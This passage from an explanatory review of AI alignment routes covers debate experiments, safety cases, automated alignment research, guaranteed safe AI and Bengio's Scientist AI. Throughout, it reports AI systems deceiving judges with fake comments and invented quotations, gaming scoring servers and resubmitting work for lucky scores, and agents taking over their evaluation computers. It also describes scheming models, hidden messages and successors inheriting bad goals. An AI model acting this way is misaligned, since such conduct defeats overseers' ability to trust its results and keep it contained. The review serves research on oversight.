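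Experiments with text gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early ones. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judges and let skilled human debaters quote from it. This worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether right or wrong. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters and hidden texts. That same year, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

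What the judge lacked can explain why these results differ. When a judge hasn't read a story, a debater can supply the missing facts with a quotation that the judge has reason to trust. A judge who can read all of a difficult computer program may instead lack the skill to understand it. A critic can point to a suspect line, but the judge still has to work out whether it is wrong. People supervising superhuman AI would face both problems, so debate's success with hidden texts is only partial evidence that it would let them supervise such AI.

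*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with judges who lack skill, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution, and scored how well the judge recognised both right and wrong solutions. In three of the five pairings of debater and judge, debate raised that score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference.

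Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. In the two of the five pairings that did not benefit, judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken. Letting the debaters reply to each other added nothing measurable, so a single critique gave almost all of the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in June and concluded in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps only when the judge is above some threshold of ability.

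Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models, with 507 participants in five experiments. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with the wrong general idea of the topic.

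| Judges | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People voting in groups, weighted | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate improved people's judgments by a statistically significant amount. But a judge who is right 57.6% of the time, when guessing would get 50%, gives a very weak training signal. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group and so had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their test gives no evidence that the rise was more than chance ($p = 1.0$). The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be chance ($p = 0.068$).

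When judges of the same kind discussed their answers in a group, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. This casts some doubt on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though the pattern reversed in groups that mixed different kinds of judges.

### Training on the judge's verdict

Most of these experiments used models that were already trained, but debate is meant to be a training method. Training puts more pressure on a judge because the model learns whatever wins. Researchers can imitate this pressure without training by sampling many answers and keeping the one the judge rates highest. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) did this on ten programming questions in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*. As the number of samples rose from 1 to 20, the judge approved more answers but fewer of them were right. Adding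 a critic removed this effect.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind then trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to debate solutions to competition-style mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). One copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, wrote a critique of it. A weaker judge, which did not learn during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share $r$ of votes in her favor, and Bob's was $1 - r$. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

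Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or from Bob. By 60% of the way through training, she did this in nearly every solution, and her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, which was only a little higher than the 72.6% peak without him. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

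The researchers also had Alice write her solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. This did worse than ordinary training, which suggests that splitting an argument into parts may not be enough to protect a weak judge.

Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote very long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The main results depend on limits of 50 to 150 words, which also keep him from fully explaining a subtle error. The researchers instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training he rarely did, since he earned nothing when Alice won. With an even weaker judge, he invented quotations. Wells and colleagues, working at the same time on easier mathematics problems, also saw accuracy rise while the critic learned to exploit the judge.

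These results don't show that honesty wins when both debaters play optimally. Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose what to defend, whereas Bob could gain only by opposing Alice. Alice and Bob share parameters, so training made one model better at both solving problems and criticizing unfairly. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the truth. He improved slowly, even though he could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they trained him only to do that. The judge was therefore at least partly responsible for his slow progress.

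### How much stronger can the debaters be?

In 2025 Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, they used four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden faults in code, and a war game. They measured ability by Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which a player rated $\Delta$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

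$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

Engels and colleagues studied nested oversight, in which a weak overseer supervises a stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. They tested four oversight games, including debate, and measured the gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system in Elo points. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91%. At a given gap, debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but success fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

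Nesting divides a large gap into smaller ones, but every step has to work, so the risk of failure grows with each step, as it does with each round of iterated amplification.

### The safety case

In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sketched how debate could form part of a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Their setting is an AI company that uses an AI agent for research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for instance by reporting false results. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest enough to prevent this. The argument needs several things that the rules of debate don't provide:

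- **A judge worth trusting.** Judges may err at random, but a dishonest debater can learn to exploit a systematic error.
- **Convergence.** Training has to bring the debaters close enough to the game's best strategies.
- **Exploration.** The model has to try enough different behaviour during training for the rewards to correct it. A model that deliberately avoids certain strategies could keep training from changing them.
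- **An answer to obfuscated arguments.** Prover-estimator debate is a candidate, for problems that have stable arguments.
- **Honesty that lasts.** The agent must not become much less honest once it starts work, so the sketch has training continue during use.
- **Room for error.** The company has to use the agent where occasional false answers don't lead to disaster.

The DeepMind experiment offers some evidence of convergence, since both players seemed to stop improving without cycling. To test exploration, the researchers instructed the models to mislead the judge, and training overrode that instruction in Alice's answers. They called this a mild test because a prompt is much easier to override than a learned goal that a model is hiding.

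Debate therefore mainly addresses outer alignment. Irving and colleagues expected it to need other methods for robustness, and the safety case has to add exploration and continued training to deal with inner alignment. Competitiveness is uncertain too. Kenton and colleagues' debate training needed more steps than ordinary training to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. They have not yet shown that the benefits extend to work without checkable answers, such as the open-ended research that the safety case is about.

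## Can AI systems be trusted to do the alignment research?

The safety case for debate concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Some developers want agents like this to work on alignment itself, and this has become a whole-problem approach of its own, called automated alignment research. People first align a system well enough for it to do the research. They then check its results and use them to align a more capable successor, which takes over the work.

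### From Superalignment to current plans

Jan Leike described this route in 2022, when he led alignment research at OpenAI. His first goal was a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. Like the recursive reward modelling he had earlier proposed with colleagues at DeepMind, the plan relied on work being easier to assess than to produce.

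OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, set up the Superalignment team to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Ten months later both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised share. This is little evidence about whether the method can work, but it points to a practical weakness in the plan, which depends on a company devoting scarce computing power to safety when that power is most valuable for building stronger models.

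Leike moved to Anthropic, which now runs experiments on automated alignment research. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that once its model Claude is better at alignment research than the best human researchers, the company might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give a fuller version of the plan before criticising it. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, and one of them is Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent debate. In their version, developers go through three stages:

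1. They build agents that can write code, run experiments and test models, and confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning that they do not covertly pursue a hidden goal.
2. They use the agents to gather evidence that the next generation is not scheming either, and automate more of the research with each generation.
3. They hand over the main responsibility for the research once agents outperform people at every relevant task.

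Each generation of research has to produce a reliable estimate of

$$P(\text{Agent } N{+}1 \text{ is not scheming} \mid \text{evidence}),$$

and developers deploy the new agent only if that probability is high enough.

### A method for finding methods

This looks a lot like iterated amplification. Both plans use each model to help make the next one safe, and both need the step between models to stay small. In amplification, though, developers choose the training procedure in advance and only the overseer gets stronger. In automated alignment research, the procedure is what the research is supposed to discover. If $T_{n+1}$ is the procedure for training the next model, then

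$$T_{n+1} = \text{Research}(H, M_n), \qquad M_{n+1} = T_{n+1}(\text{data}).$$

$T_{n+1}$ could be amplification, debate or something that nobody has thought of yet. This makes the plan hard to refute, because researchers can respond to an objection to any one method by trying another. It also makes the plan hard to examine, because critics can't question how an unknown method would behave in the way they could question whether Christiano's tree of people would behave well.

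The plan does well on training competitiveness, one of Hubinger's four points, since companies are automating AI research anyway. For outer and inner alignment, it relies on people to align the first automated researcher with methods they already understand, and on automated researchers to find methods for every later system. The plan covers every step, so it counts as a whole-problem approach, but it delegates the hardest steps instead of describing them.

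### Weak teachers and strong students

The Superalignment team's best-known experiment concerned supervision. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues used a small model as a stand-in for human supervisors and a large one as a stand-in for superhuman AI. They trained the large model on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones, and measured the share of the gap in performance that it recovered:

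$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct answers} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, a student trained on its answers scores 75%, and the same student would score 80% after training on correct answers, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when an added loss term rewarded confidence in its own answers. The results were much worse for training reward models, the task closest to real alignment work. GPT-4 may also have done well because GPT-2's mistakes are hard to imitate. A superhuman model could find human mistakes easier to predict, and so learn to repeat them.

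By 2026 Anthropic could hand this research problem to AI systems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of chat preferences. Their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

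Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the winning method also recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, while the runner-up made programming results worse. A third method, which had scored 0.78, produced an improvement too small to distinguish from noise when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The researchers suspect they applied it badly, but they also found that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

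The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and see the score, so some agents changed one prediction at a time and worked out the hidden answers from whether the score rose. In the programming task, which was to judge whether code was correct without being told, agents ran the code and looked at the result. Wen and colleagues patched their setup, and the agents found new tricks. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, which they could do because the problem had a correct answer to compare against.

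### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Other projects at Anthropic addressed faults in models that people actually use. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) reported an agent that reduced problems such as sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) with little human help. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this to ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts, leaks of private information and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Anthropic's blog calls the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's narrower title describes it better.

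For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model of two to seven billion parameters. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, and had about 30 minutes of training on one processor to try it. A method's score on each of three to five benchmarks was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero overall. They rejected any method that made the model measurably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before it ran.

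The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the distance on each of the ten faults. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly still worked in Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to design a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts per fault. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which is common for first drafts when the score is a geometric mean, because a zero on any component makes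 the whole score zero. Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' results. If 150 methods were equally good, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison and conclude that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

Most of those methods came from published work. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on an idea from 2023. The study shows that agents can search quickly among known approaches, which is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether they could find a new one when the known approaches stop working.

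In the experiment closest to the full plan, the model doing the research was, unusually, slightly less capable than the model it was trying to fix. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to fix all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the distance to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was searching for solutions that improved the Petri score, so the score was not an independent test. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the released model's training covered far more than these ten faults. The researchers did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

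Afterwards a monitor looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two thirds of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write its intentions in its reasoning. But the monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it could have missed tricks that the agent didn't recognize as cheating.

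No outside group seems to have replicated either study yet, although Anthropic has published the code. Related work suggests that people are still needed for other parts of research. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) found that people still played a pivotal role when they designed new benchmarks with agents, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents were not good enough at locating cheating in research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reported that agents could do all the engineering for two open research questions but had trouble changing their approach when their first hypotheses failed. Chen and colleagues found that giving agents a human idea to start from did not help. This does not really conflict with the other two studies, because Chen and colleagues gave their agents fixed benchmarks to optimise, while the agents in the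 other studies had to decide what would count as a good result.

### Research that nobody can grade

How far automation can go depends on how people tell good research from bad. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes three cases.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A measured quantity improves | Reducing a model's rate of sycophancy |
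| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether weak supervision brings out a strong model's abilities |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Deciding whether a plan for superintelligence would work |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds because people have a good record of judging science. Their record on philosophy and forecasting is much worse, and experts still disagree about which conceptual alignment research is good. Human ratings are therefore a poor training signal for such research.

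Bowkis and colleagues think that errors in judging evidence could defeat the plan to have AI systems do alignment research, even if no agent ever schemes. A benchmark score measures performance on that benchmark, and somebody has to judge what it implies about a more capable model in situations too dangerous to test. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment an error may not be exposed until a misaligned system has been released.

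They give several reasons why an agent's errors could be harder to find than a person's. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model also share their blind spots, so a hundred agents may agree for the same bad reason.

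Shared blind spots matter most when people combine the evidence. Suppose they initially think that a new model is as likely as not to be scheming. Ten papers each describe a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes 55% of the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.25%. But suppose that all ten tests rely on the same assumption about how models represent goals, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it holds, a scheming model passes each test half the time, and if it is false, a scheming model passes every test. Each paper's figure of 55% is still correct, since $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.55$. The chance of scheming after ten passes is now

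$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1}{1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1} \approx 9\%,$$

which is about 36 times higher. A reviewer who checked every paper separately would find nothing wrong.

Debate and amplification do not yet solve this. According to Bowkis and colleagues, both methods assume that the answers to subquestions are simple to combine, which is not true when the answers are uncertain and related in unknown ways. Some subquestions will still require judgments on which experts disagree.

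### Is the plan circular?

An automated researcher has to be trustworthy before anyone relies on its research, but the purpose of that research is to learn how to make AI systems trustworthy. Carlsmith replies that the first automated researcher only needs to match the best human experts. Building a trustworthy one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build an aligned superintelligence without help could also build the researcher. People who could never align a superintelligence on their own might still be able to align a researcher that could help them do it.

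The objection is more serious for conceptual research. If building an aligned AI system that does conceptual research requires major conceptual advances, people can't leave those advances to the system they are trying to build. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it doesn't require them. He compares the task to building an AI system that does physics, which doesn't require developers to do much physics themselves. He thinks developers mainly need much more of the experimental alignment work that people already know how to judge.

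Automated experiments could then improve methods for judging conceptual work. Researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure which forms of AI assistance help people find them. They could train a model only on text from before a certain date and score its forecasts of later events. They could also keep new results in string theory out of a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. These experiments are similar to sandwiching but use harder material.

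People can also judge a piece of work by how it came about. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob doesn't seem able to invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. If researchers could establish that a model was honestly trying to help, they could rely on its arguments somewhat beyond what they could check. A scheming model would undermine this kind of evidence, and it might also hold back its best research.

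Carlsmith's replies show that the plan isn't circular in principle. The physics analogy is weaker in practice, because developers can use experiments to check whether an AI physicist is right, and they have no comparable test for an argument about superintelligence. Carlsmith also concedes that even the safety case for the first automated researcher is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He thinks people can do this for the first system without much AI help. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that people could get the estimate wrong and never find out.

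### Can each model align the next?

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic supports automating alignment research but thinks people still need to work on the hard problems now. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, he argues that automation will probably be incomplete when those problems arrive, and that aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of them. People who have never worked on the problems also won't know what to ask an automated researcher to do or how to judge its progress. If companies are racing, the automated researcher may not have enough time to finish.

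Hubinger considers current models fairly well aligned. He thinks it would be a close choice between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a typical person. But he worries that this success comes from a period when people can still read what a model did and see whether it was bad. In early 2024 he gave a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from training models to pursue results in the world over long periods, as a company's chief executive does, because such training rewards gaining resources and power. He thought developers had not really encountered this problem yet. Since then, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has given Christiano and others reason to think that reward training already produces a milder version of it.

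A reader replied to the post with an argument by induction: Claude 3 Opus is aligned, and an aligned model can help people align a slightly more capable one. The reader argued that the new model is weaker than its predecessor for most of its training, so developers can give it good values early and preserve them. If something goes wrong, the reader added, developers can learn from it, as engineers do when a bridge collapses.

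It matters what the first model is aligned to do, because one that is kind and honest in conversation may still cut corners in research. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's own finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat by default on 45% of programming tasks that are impossible to do honestly. Research on an unsolved problem can look much like an impossible task to the agent doing it.

Earlier evidence for the inductive step came from the 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which people got useful answers from an unreliable assistant but nobody trained a successor. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is much better evidence, because a weaker model improved a stronger one. But the two models scored close together, at 156 and 158, on an index that combines many benchmarks, and people could already measure the faults involved. A proper test of the induction would need several generations, because even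 a small loss at each step could add up. Researchers would have to let each newly aligned model do the research for the next, and then look for faults that the earlier models had not been told about.

Hubinger first replied to the reader that AI capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between successive models should widen. Another participant objected that whether the gap widens depends on the unit. If successive models can complete tasks of 4, 8 and 16 hours, the gap doubles in hours but stays the same in doublings. The induction depends on how much harder it becomes for one model to catch the next one's mistakes, and nobody has a good measure of that across generations.

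His other, more worrying answer is that a misaligned model wouldn't need to seize power itself if people relied on it to design its successor. It could give the successor its own goals and let that more capable system seize power. The induction can survive many visible failures because people can learn from them, as engineers do when a bridge falls. But a single hidden failure could pass to every later model.

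### How much time is left

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it already had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Superalignment team's four years would have ended in July 2027.

OpenAI may miss its target, which is for AI research in general. The research that makes models more capable is mostly of the first two kinds in Carlsmith's table, so it will probably be easier to automate than the conceptual part of alignment. Suppose AI systems make capability research five times faster and alignment research twice as fast. Three years of progress in capabilities would then take about seven months, and alignment researchers would do about 14 months' worth of work in that time. That is less than half the work they would do at today's speeds over the same gain in capabilities.

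Experiments on alignment may also get slower. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a method in half an hour, so one agent had time for up to 96 training runs in 48 hours. If a fault appears only after a model has worked on its own for two days, the same agent would have time for only one run. Carlsmith therefore thinks that even with automation, developers still need to hold back on capabilities, and must also put enough computing power and staff into the safety work.

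Before 2028, developers could start testing whether people can check alignment research done by AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one AI system hide errors in a collection of papers while reviewers with AI help try to find them. If the reviewers missed many of the errors, the test result would give developers a reason to delay handing the research over to AI systems.

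## Which complete routes do not rely on a chain of AI-assisted overseers?

Amplification, debate and automated alignment research all rely on people, helped by AI, to judge the work of each new generation of models. If that judgment fails once models pass some level of ability, all three plans could fail together. Four other routes rely instead on proofs about what an AI system produces, a predictor without goals, a machine's uncertainty about what people want, or a mathematical theory of agents.

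### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed that an AI system should come with a proof, to a stated degree of confidence, that it won't cause certain harms. The proof needs three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that people will accept
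- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

A specification might limit how much the system adds to the risk of harm. If $W$ is the set of world models that experts consider possible, the proof has to show that

$$P_w(\text{harm} \mid \text{system acts}) - P_w(\text{harm} \mid \text{system does nothing}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } w \in W.$$

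For a simpler example with invented numbers, suppose that a power grid fails if its frequency drifts more than 0.5 hertz from its target. Each second, a controller removes a fifth of the drift $x$, and a disturbance $d$ of at most 0.05 hertz adds to it:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + d_t.$$

An AI system outputs the claim that a drift which starts below 0.25 hertz will stay below it. We can check this by calculating $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.25$, which covers every future second without any simulation. Such a bound could be very hard to find for a real grid, but an untrusted AI system can look for it if a small trusted program checks the result. The proof still depends on its assumption about disturbances. If a storm can cause disturbances of 0.2 hertz, the grid can fail within four seconds.

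In Dalrymple's version of the route, developers keep powerful AI inside a containment vessel, as they would uranium. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he explains that the contained system would design something useful, such as software or a small neural network with one job, and prove that the design meets its specification. People would take out only the design. They would add perhaps 50 tie-breaking criteria, until only one answer is best, so that the system couldn't hide a message in its choice of design. If a million face mask designs were equally good, that choice could carry about 20 bits. Dalrymple guesses that tasks with unique answers generate 5–12% of GDP.

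This approach depends mostly on the world model. Nathan Labenz, the interviewer, objected that it seems to shift his uncertainty from the AI system to the model, which he would now have to trust instead. Dalrymple replied that the science behind infrastructure is well established and has fairly simple laws. The proofs may be too complicated for anyone to follow, but many thousands of scientists, with AI help, could audit the assumptions behind them. The model also doesn't have to predict everything. For instance, it might support a proof that the chance of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1% without forecasting the weather.

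This is a good reply for masks and power grids, but a much weaker one for harms that depend on how people react, such as manipulation or a financial panic, because nobody has simple and reliable laws for those. Dalrymple also calls containment the easy part, although he admits that the strongest level of security he envisions is still out of reach. That same month, OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their own evaluation, which suggests that containment will not be easy with ordinary precautions.

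### How the UK programme changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024 and ends in 2027. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to show that AI with mathematical guarantees could do valuable work in areas where safety is critical. He also wanted to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

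The programme has since dropped much of this plan. ARIA had intended to award a single £18 million grant for specialised machine learning through a competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the competition because he would probably have chosen no winner. He expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she writes that the £18 million went to building tools for formal proof, and that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely.

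Only the Dutch company ASML now makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Dalrymple attributes the lost consensus to China's attempt to build its own. He thinks even a failed attempt makes an agreement to slow down unattractive to both sides, but he still considers an agreement against misuse feasible.

Safeguarded AI now concentrates on cybersecurity, where an earlier American programme, HACMS, used software components with proofs of correctness. Ammann notes that these components withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. But people had to write the proofs, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the software. Safeguarded AI's plan depends on many AI agents being able to write them much faster. So far the programme has mainly produced theory. In July Dalrymple said that there was no world-modelling tool to try yet, and that he expected useful ones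 by the end of 2027.

The revised programme could make important software much safer, but it is no longer a complete route because it relies on someone else to supply aligned AI systems. Dalrymple now expects both aligned and rogue systems to exist, and wants the tools to help the aligned ones prove things to one another and cooperate in defence. Ammann lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

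### Why Dalrymple became more optimistic

According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. By July he put it below 5%.

The reason was a change in his view of the models, not progress on proofs. He had told the *Guardian*, as Antena 3's *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI* reports, that the science needed to guarantee that advanced systems are reliable was unlikely to arrive in time. In *Dialogue*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour that month, he argued that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models had grasped the "natural abstraction" of goodness instead of just mirroring human values. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different minds would arrive at because it summarises the world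 efficiently, as "tree" does. John Wentworth has made such concepts central to a plan for understanding agency, which he describes in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022).

Dalrymple thinks that training on human writing makes a model slightly good to begin with, and that training it to judge its own answers by written principles makes it better. He thinks rewarding it for passing automatic checks has the opposite effect, and he blames such rewards for the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model. He expects companies to correct this because misaligned products don't sell.

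Much of his evidence comes from long conversations with models about wisdom and ethics, and he admits that he can't pass it on. A model that had learned only what thoughtful people approve of would probably give similar answers, so the conversations don't distinguish the two explanations. Others who work on current models are more cautious. Jan Leike, quoted in Transformer, says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet, and Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agree that alignment hasn't been tested on superhuman systems.

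Dalrymple's estimate also does not count biological humans gradually losing power to AI as a failure in itself. He considers this loss inevitable but not necessarily bad. Someone who does count it as a failure would need a much higher estimate, even if they agreed with him about everything else.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a system that understands the world but has no goals of its own. It would answer questions by estimating probabilities and giving explanations. It could serve as a guardrail around an ordinary AI agent by estimating the probability that each proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea.

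He presented a safety argument that December in the last part of *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), a conference tutorial. The plan starts by rewriting the training data so that every statement is true. A web page claiming that vaccines cause autism becomes the statement "someone wrote that vaccines cause autism", while well-established facts appear in a different form, as facts. The developers then train a network $Q$ to approximate the answer that ideal reasoning from the data $D$ would give:

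$$Q(y \mid x, D) \approx P(y \mid x, D).$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ is a possible answer. Users can ask what a person would say, or use the factual form to ask what is true.

The argument depends most on the claim that this training won't produce a hidden agent. Bengio measures agency by how unlikely it is that random behaviour would achieve the same result. If a game of Go takes about 100 good moves, and a random move is good enough 1% of the time, the chance of playing that well by luck is

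$$0.01^{100} = 10^{-200},$$

which corresponds to about 664 bits of agency. Deliberately harming many people against their will would take far more coordinated actions, so predictors able to do it are an extremely small fraction of all possible predictors.

Rarity alone is weak evidence, because good predictors are also extremely rare and training still finds them. Bengio therefore adds that training must never reward a prediction for its effects. The network learns only from a fixed set of past data, with no trial and error in the world, so nothing pushes it towards answers that would bring about a particular future. This is a serious advantage over training agents for results, which Christiano blames for the cheating in July.

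But predicting people well requires modelling their plans, and Hubinger had doubted that anyone could cleanly separate modelling from optimising in his discussion of microscope AI. Bengio replies that a perfect predictor would resemble the laws of physics, which describe agents without being agents themselves. That describes the result of training with unlimited data and computing power, and it doesn't establish how close a real network will come.

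Honesty raises the same problem as the SmartVault. The factual form of Bengio's statements is meant to specify what is true, not what people would accept as true. An ideal reasoner would presumably understand it that way, but it is unclear whether a trained network would do so for facts that nobody can check. Bengio addressed this point in his talk with arguments, not experiments.

The guardrail also needs a very strict threshold. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and agents take a million actions that each fall just under that limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The guardrail must also predict the plans of agents that may be more capable than it is. Bengio can reply that it can block an action without certainty that the action would cause harm, but a cautious guardrail will also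 block a lot of useful work.

### Assistance games

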